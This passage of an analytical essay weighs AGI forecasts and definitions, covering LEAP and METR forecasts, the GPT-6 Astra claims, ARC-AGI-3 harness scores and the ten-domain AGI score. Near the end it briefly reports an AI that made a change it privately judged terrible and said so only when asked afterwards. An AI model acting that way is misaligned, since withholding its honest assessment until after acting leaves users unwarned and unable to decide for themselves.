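One forecast, at the other extreme, has no criteria at all. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, published its 2026 edition on 8 October. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts, one of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The others are much more specific. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents. Another is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research with equal time and compute. This second example is fairly close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and someone could at least try to test it.

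The publishers plan to grade the forecasts in 2027, so they will have to choose a definition after seeing what happened, and the result would depend more on that choice than on anything the forecasters knew in October 2026. Under Metaculus's easier list, the forecast could come true because someone got an AI to play an Atari game, while LEAP's criteria would require a product that beats strong professionals in every desk job.

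The report's past grades show that vague wording can make a forecast hard to settle. Of 69 forecasts graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 23 as misses and 13 as partial successes. In 2025 it predicted that AI agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery" from start to finish. Several groups announced discoveries, but the graders recorded a partial success because people did not broadly agree that they were significant. There is much more room to disagree about what counts as "AGI" than about what counts as "meaningful".

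### How the forecasters have done so far

Nobody can score a forecast for the 2050s yet, but LEAP's members also make forecasts for the next year or two. In the spring 2026 survey, they predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

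Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings. Over the roughly eight months to the end of December, that is one doubling every seven months, the pace METR had measured for 2019 to early 2025. By spring 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period after 2023, which would have given nearly six hours by the end of the year. The experts seem to have assumed a return to the older, slower trend.

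They expected much slower progress after that. Their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so the two medians imply roughly three years per doubling from 2027 on. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. METR's November estimate of about 40 hours at 50% reliability suggests that AI has already passed eight hours at 80% reliability. The two conversion curves described earlier put the corresponding 80% horizon at 10 to 13 hours, though most of the human times in METR's new tasks are estimates.

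In October 2026, Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with results on several other measures. These included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competitive programming.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
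| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

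Todd attributes part of his error to treating exponential growth as linear. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark like one from 10% to 12%, but on an exponential curve it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had also set many forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one, because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster one would last. In the other direction, he now thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

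The 2022 tournament gives longer-range evidence, which the Forecasting Research Institute assessed in September 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and AI specialists had given 24.6%. These figures don't fully measure accuracy, because averaging only over events that happened favors anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. But both groups were surprised, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were surprised more. Hadshar had warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters would be as accurate about AI or distant dates as they had been on their usual questions, which were mostly short-range and about geopolitics and economics.

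### From a missed year to a missed decade

The effect of such errors on LEAP's conditional median of 2050 depends on their cause. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, AI reached about three hours some seven months early and would then have continued at the expected pace. Moving the panel's dates seven months earlier makes almost no difference. If the panelists misjudged the pace, the error grows with the length of the forecast. They assumed a doubling every seven months for the rest of 2026, and METR now finds one every 3.6 months. If every step towards AGI goes twice as fast as they expected, the conditional median moves from 2050 to about 2038 and the overall median from about 2057 to about 2042.

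LEAP's members have changed their long-range views only slightly so far. The institute asks them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average among superforecasters rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

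A panelist could defend 2050 by arguing that benchmarks are a poor guide to work in every occupation, and that fast progress in software is weak evidence about the slowest one. This is reasonable because LEAP's definition depends on the last occupation that AI surpasses, and none of the forecasts scored so far measures that. The panelist would still need to explain why the slowest occupation is decades behind.

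The panel's successes give less support to a late date than they seem to. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Those forecasts concern how quickly people adopt AI, while LEAP's rule requires only that the system be on sale, work well enough and cost no more than five times as much as a person. If adoption is slow, GDP and employment could look normal for years after the system goes on sale.

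## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a few months after LEAP's experts forecast AGI for 2050. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In an interview recorded before the launch and summarised by Bu (2026) for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, he did not commit to one model, but thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

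Huang's post had no such hedge. The post, which Kanchwala prints in full in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, begins with the number of Nvidia chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and ends with 400,000 more "coming online next". Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly did, which is a good reason to ask him for a test but isn't evidence about what Astra can do.

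Huang had made the claim before, using a different standard. In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, a definition he didn't mention in September (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless and suggested that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. An AI that is general only for certain tasks is not general in any usual sense.

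The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. The Next Web credits Brockman with one of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans", but that isn't a test either. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the phrase in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, asking which humans it refers to, what the AI has to be smarter at, and with what tools.

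### What the definitions disagree about

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The term spread in the early 2000s, after Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title.

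Goertzel's community emphasized the word "general" at a time when most AI research was on programs that did one thing, such as playing chess. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google distinguishes how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. Many people now use "AGI" for a system that is both general and better than people, which earlier researchers would have called superintelligence.

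In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. To pass, an AI would have to be able to do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do, including physical ones. He proposed measuring progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. An advantage of the test is that employers already know how to judge whether someone can do a job. Because the test includes physical jobs, it also makes AGI depend partly on robotics.

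OpenAI's 2018 Charter also defines AGI in terms of work, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is quite different from Nilsson's definition because "most" lets an AI qualify while it is still bad at many jobs, and "outperform" excludes an AI that is merely acceptable. The Charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, which can determine whether an AI qualifies. If desk work makes up 40% of all work by value, and an AI outperforms people at 90% of desk work but at no physical work, then it outperforms them at 36% of all work, which isn't "most". If only desk work counts, the figure is 90%, and the AI is AGI.

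François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, rejected performance as a measure of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough training data, a developer can train a system to do almost any task well, so a high score may reflect the training more than the system. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a program that learns to fill in a tax return from the instructions alone is more intelligent than one that needs a million examples, even if both then make the same number of mistakes.

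*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI does most of these tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" AGI matches at least the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" AGI at least the 99th. The scale measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. LEAP's panelists were asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals, so they were forecasting something close to Expert AGI, two levels above what Morris and colleagues thought ChatGPT had reached in 2023.

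Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, set a more concrete test in December 2024, when they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film well enough to know when to laugh, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Roytburg presents the list as a practical version of the standard of "a well-educated adult", but hardly any well-educated adults could do any of those three, so almost all would fail even if they did the other seven perfectly.

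None of these definitions includes a limit on cost, whereas LEAP's rule and the survey definition of HLMI both do. Under the Charter's wording, an AI could count as AGI even if nobody could afford to use it.

### One model against each definition

OpenAI tested Astra mostly on mathematics, science, software and operating a computer. The company reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are hard to relate to the definitions of AGI, because most of the definitions compare an AI with people, and a typical office worker might score higher or lower than 72.6% on OSWorld.

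The table applies each definition to Astra as OpenAI released it in September.

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI researchers (broad reading) | Ability across many fields, at no fixed level | Met, probably by models from 2023 or earlier |
| Nilsson (2005) | Able to do the jobs people are paid for, including physical ones | Missed; nobody has measured what share of jobs it could do |
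| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | Untested |
| Chollet (2019) | Efficient at learning new skills, with no set threshold | Strong on ARC-AGI-3, a test of this ability; otherwise untested |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging (2023) | As good as an unskilled person at a wide range of cognitive tasks | Met |
| Levels of AGI: Competent (2023) | As good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Untested as a whole |
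| Marcus and Brundage (2024) | Eight of ten tasks | Not shown; good evidence on one or two |
| Huang (March 2026) | Able to create a $1 billion company | Untested |

OpenAI's GDPval test is relevant to its Charter. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. However, EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article on Astra's test scores that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the model. A high score would have considerably strengthened Brockman's claim but not settled it, because GDPval uses separate, well-described tasks and the Charter's definition of AGI requires high autonomy.

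Astra's best evidence on the Marcus–Brundage list is for the task of converting proofs into checkable form. Within days of the launch, OpenAI presented an AI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Astra converted it. The proof was very hard, but it is only one, and the task requires converting arbitrary proofs. The proof itself is a good candidate for a discovery of Nobel calibre, but a more capable internal model found it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined work of several. A company's AIs could together pass eight of the tasks without any one of them passing all eight.

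The society's comparison also shows how little anyone had tested Astra on the older proposals. It cites evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to produce something its designers can't explain. Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" asks a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra can't do without a robot.

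### Two scores on the same test

Brockman's strongest evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests that Chollet began. It puts an AI into small interactive environments, similar to simple video games, without telling it the rules or the goal. The AI has to explore, work out the goal and then achieve it. The test is fairly close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, since the AI can't have learned the particular games in advance.

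ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, while OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9%. Both scores are correct, and ARC Prize recorded both. They come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning from one request to the next. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

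There is a reasonable case for each harness. People playing a new game remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so removing a model's reasoning between moves gives it a handicap that no human player has. On the other hand, the standard harness treats all models alike, and deciding what to write down is arguably part of the skill. If someone had announced beforehand that 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would amount to AGI, Astra would have qualified with one harness and fallen well short with the other. Even with that exact threshold, the answer would have depended on whether "the system" meant the model alone or the model with its memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but again only with the adapter.

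ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The foundation still didn't call Astra AGI, and it cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. A system that learns small games well can still lack most of the other abilities people associate with AGI. The foundation's own ARC-AGI-3 contest illustrates this, since Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, though the two scores may not be directly comparable.

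### AGI as a contract term

For several years, the definition of AGI had direct financial consequences for OpenAI. When Microsoft began investing in the company in 2019, it received rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim.

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a financial standard for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement that it had met this standard.

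A profit threshold is easy to quantify, but profit depends on the market as much as on the AI. A narrow system could pass the threshold if it sold well enough, and competitors with equally good products could force prices down so far that a fully general system missed it. The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic might leave the industry looking like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but much less than Google or Apple. In that case, the contract's definition of AGI would be met years later, even if the AI's capabilities were the same.

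The companies changed the terms again in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran until 2032, even after AGI, while its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel verified AGI. The announcement didn't define AGI, so the panel would have to decide what counted, and the companies had not yet chosen its members.

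A further amendment, in April 2026, removed the dependence on AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far its technology has advanced. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger but a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A year earlier, his welcoming reporters to the AGI era might have raised a legal question, but under the amended agreement it did not affect what either company owed the other.

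### The case that AGI is here

The best argument that AGI has arrived dates from 2023 and doesn't depend on Astra. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued that language models were already AGI because they could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Predicting the next word of any text requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and a system that has learned to do it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. On this view, later models are improved versions of an AGI that already existed.

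An essay in *Nature* in February 2026 similarly argued that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. If people count as generally intelligent despite their gaps, it seems unfair to disqualify an AI for having different ones.

Brockman's own argument was more specific to Astra. He said in his interview that for the past two years an AI could use a piece of software only if someone had built a connector to it, and that many programs had no way to connect. Astra can operate almost any program through the screen, as people do. This makes an existing ability usable in many more places, so the model is more general even if it is no better at reasoning.

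Marcus and two colleagues answered the *Nature* essay in the same journal. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus explains that they think such claims confuse high benchmark scores with the real-world flexibility that AGI originally meant. His reaction to the new model in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) was more favourable than his reputation might suggest. He called it a genuine advance and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had recommended for years. But he considered the robustness of that ability unknown, and expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks whose results are hard to check.

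This is the most useful objection because it implies a prediction. It already has some support, since AI agents do much worse on OpenAI's everyday research than on METR's checkable tasks.

Other objections depend more on the choice of definition. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet. This applies Chollet's standard to training as well as use, and Astra does badly on it no matter how few moves it needs to learn a game. Someone who cares about what AI can do at work has no particular reason to accept that standard, since employers don't usually care how much a good accountant had to read to learn the job.

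Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very probably right, but this counts against Astra only if AGI must match people at everything. The Charter's definition requires only "most", so a few such failures would make no difference under it. Goertzel found that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do, and faster, would be AGI on almost any of these definitions, so his objection has force only if the work he gave Astra was routine.

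Halperin, who thinks that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His example is about autonomy, which the Charter requires but the *Nature* essay's standard doesn't. OpenAI says it improved unsupervised computer use in Astra, so the anecdote is poor evidence against Brockman's claim.

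Johnson instead objects to the question itself. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because in her view no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, this is a reason to withhold judgment, and it counts equally against anyone who is sure that AGI hasn't arrived.

Critics and supporters mostly accept the same scores, so much of their disagreement is about what AGI means. Agüera y Arcas's definition puts its arrival in 2023 or earlier, Huang's in September 2026, and Marcus's in some unknown later year. All three could agree on what Astra can do today and still give these dates. The remaining dispute is over how well Astra handles messy, unfamiliar work, and there was little public evidence about that when Brockman and Huang made their claims.

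### Is AGI worth dating at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the date of AGI's arrival doesn't matter under any definition, because no level of ability brings sudden effects once an AI reaches it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable event with immediate military consequences. They argue that an AI that crossed some threshold of generality would look much like the model before it. Its economic effects would come later, as organisations found uses for it and changed how they worked, which could take decades.

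If AGI is defined by ability, the date it arrives predicts little about the economy, but if it is defined by economic effects, its arrival can only be dated in retrospect, after the time when governments and companies needed to act. Either way, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody a reason to do anything differently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds a similar view for other reasons. Shortly before Astra's launch he called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", and preferred to describe a continuous ramp towards superintelligence. Walsh agreed that AGI is a marketing term but replied that it isn't meaningless to OpenAI, because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term, also regards the human level as an arbitrary point.

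Investors behaved roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%. CoreWeave, a data centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, which one analyst attributed to OpenAI having the best model again. Halperin thinks share prices are a poor guide, because they also reflect competition and risk, and that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) are a better one. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real rates. If investors believed AI would soon bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%, but they are far lower. This evidence is about expected growth, so it bears on transformative AI but can't show whether Astra is AGI under the Charter or any other definition based on ability.

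The most serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from forecasts of automated AI research. If AI could take over that research inside one company, it might improve very quickly before most businesses had adopted it, and their slow adoption wouldn't delay it. A threshold could then matter a great deal, but it would be the automation of AI research, which a system could reach while failing Nilsson's test, the coffee test and most of the Marcus–Brundage list. The reply is therefore a good reason for forecasting when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, but a rather weak one for forecasting when AGI will.

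Sarma and colleagues come close to this position in their review for RAND. They define AGI much as the Charter does, but they would replace the question of when it will arrive with the question of how to prepare for a range of futures. They still want governments to set triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both triggers are narrower than AGI, and a government could act on them without deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent. But officials would still have to define these triggers more precisely. How close METR's latest estimate of a work week at 50% reliability is to the first trigger depends on how often the AI has to succeed, and officials would have to agree on what "substantially" means to judge whether AI had reached the second.

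## The ten-domain AGI score: how weighting changes the distance left

Most definitions of AGI give no way to measure how far a particular model falls short. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to provide one. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult", and scores models from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 27%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%, or 58% in an earlier version of the paper. The co-authors include Marcus, who disputes that AGI has arrived, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the score.

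### Ten abilities, ten points each

The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which many modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists built it using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together across people. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10 points.

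| Domain | Examples of what a model must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in exams for American high-school students | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Answer questions about a long document, find typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete visual patterns, plan a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film it has just watched | 2 | 4 |
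| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story from two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate shapes mentally, spot impossible physics in a video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech, compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text, react to a signal, move a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
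| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many items have a pass mark. On Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles in many IQ tests, a model gets one point for beating half of people and two for beating 90%. It takes the test once with pictures and once with the puzzles described in words. In one test of memory storage, the examiner gives the model a story, followed by 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the story in a new session. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage.

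Anyone can work out the score by grading a model by hand instead of running an automatic benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals.

### A line through two scores

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take a little under 42 months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

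The individual domain scores give little reason to trust this line. Mathematics and the reading and writing domain supplied 10 of the 30 points, but GPT-5 has full marks in both, so they can't add any more. Vision and hearing supplied another 10, and GPT-4 had scored zero in both because it could not process images or sound. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points, did not improve. If each domain followed its own straight line, the total would stop at 77% in late 2032.

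A model with no memory storage can't score more than 90%. The projected line reaches 90% in spring 2028, and any further rise has to come from memory storage. Both memory storage scores are zero, so we can't use them to estimate when that rise will start.

Adam Khoja, another co-author, made a more careful forecast. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gave a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott went through the weak domains one by one and judged that ordinary engineering could probably fix all of them except memory storage. For instance, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, and the pass mark is below 5%, but Anthropic's models were already making far fewer such errors. The SimpleQA item is worth four points, or about four months on the line.

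Khoja and Hiscott expect that memory storage will require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. A score above 95% requires more than half marks in every domain, so Khoja's date depends on that breakthrough arriving in time. He expects it mainly because the leading companies are working on the problem and have plausible ideas. This is a sensible judgment about research, but it isn't based on a trend. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

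### Averages that punish weak domains

The total is ten times the average of the domain scores, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an AI could then look general while lacking an essential ability altogether. He proposed using the generalized mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

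*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the *n*th root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. The lower *p* is, the more a weak domain lowers the result.

Suppose an AI has only two abilities, with scores of 90 and 10. The arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, and the minimum is 10. The table compares this AI with a balanced one and shows two ways of improving it by ten points.

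| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10 |
| 100 and 10 | 55 | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| 90 and 20 | 55 | 42 | 33 | 20 |

Which ability improves doesn't matter under the arithmetic mean, but nearly all the benefit under the other rules comes from improving the weak one.

Fourati's score is the average of the generalized mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. A zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero and leaves the harmonic mean undefined, so Fourati replaced each zero with a tiny floor, which he chose for numerical convenience. His results match a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of 1% would raise GPT-5's score from 24% to about 36%.

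The next table extends a straight line under each rule. Apart from the first row, it uses the older 58% profile, as Fourati did.

| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Generalized mean, *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% | Early 2029 |
| Fourati's score with a 1% floor | 12% | 36% | Late 2031 |
| Fourati's score as published | 7% | 24% | 2036 |
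| Minimum | 0% | 0% | Never |

All five rows are about the same event, because each average reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. Switching from the arithmetic mean to Fourati's score therefore doesn't change what AGI means or when it will arrive. The seven years between 2029 and 2036 come entirely from drawing straight lines through different averages of the same two models' scores. A lower score doesn't always give a later date. With *p* at 0.5, both models score lower than under the arithmetic mean, but the date stays the same because the missing points and the recent gain grow in almost the same proportion.

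Linear extrapolation is especially unsuitable for Fourati's score because one new method could raise it sharply. He imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% on memory storage and was otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but the score by his formula would rise from 24% to about 55%, a bigger gain than from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The lower score still has some merit as a description of present models. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, so the weakest one limits the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, and they warn that a model could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They publish the ten scores alongside the total, which avoids having to pick an average. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2,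 a set of visual puzzles. That is weak support, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its designers made the questions.

### Which abilities count

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally because they wanted to reward breadth and don't know which abilities matter most in an AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights for the domains lead to odd results among the narrower abilities within them, where planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

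Reweighting the ten domains changes the score but not the meaning of 100%, as long as each domain keeps some weight. Adding or removing a domain changes the definition of AGI itself. Here is what several choices do to the line, using the arithmetic mean throughout:

| What counts | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains equally | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Memory storage counted twice | 25% | 52% | Late 2029 |
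| Memory storage left out | 30% | 63% | Spring 2028 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics left out | 13% | 40% | End of 2030 |
| Half the weight on physical ability, scored at zero | 14% | 29% | Early 2037 |

The weights in the last row come from *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also starts from CHC theory but bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor ability. The line in that row reaches 100% in 2037, even though an AI with no body could never score more than 50%.

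CHC theory includes physical abilities, but according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 that includes smell and touch. They explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors. However, they kept auditory processing, so a well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for it without being any less intelligent.

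The 100% mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require knowing multivariable calculus and outscoring 90% of people on Raven's matrices. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list rather than a typical graduate. If a typical graduate would score 85%, the line reaches that level in November 2027, more than a year before 100%.

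### Do human abilities fit machines?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers it a strength that the ten-domain structure comes from existing theory, because nobody can quietly drop a domain after a model fails it. It also distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from the tests and weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose for AI.

The theory describes how people differ from one another. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices usually does well on other unfamiliar problems, so a short test reveals a lot about them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this correlation may not hold for AI, which is one of their reasons for equal weights. Equal weights don't fully solve the problem, because a test may measure something different in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when given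 a description in words instead of a picture. An engineer also found that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when he enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, a change people would hardly notice. For a machine, a picture test of reasoning is therefore partly a test of visual perception, which is a good argument for giving the puzzles in both words and pictures.

Factor analysis is also limited because it finds abilities in which people differ, so it can miss one that nearly everyone has and a machine might lack. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, describes an AI that made a change as requested and then, when asked, said the change was a terrible idea. The post compares it to a hairdresser who gives a customer the haircut they asked for and then says it looks awful. None of the ten domains clearly tests whether an AI would warn the user before making the change.

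### Does a notebook count as memory?

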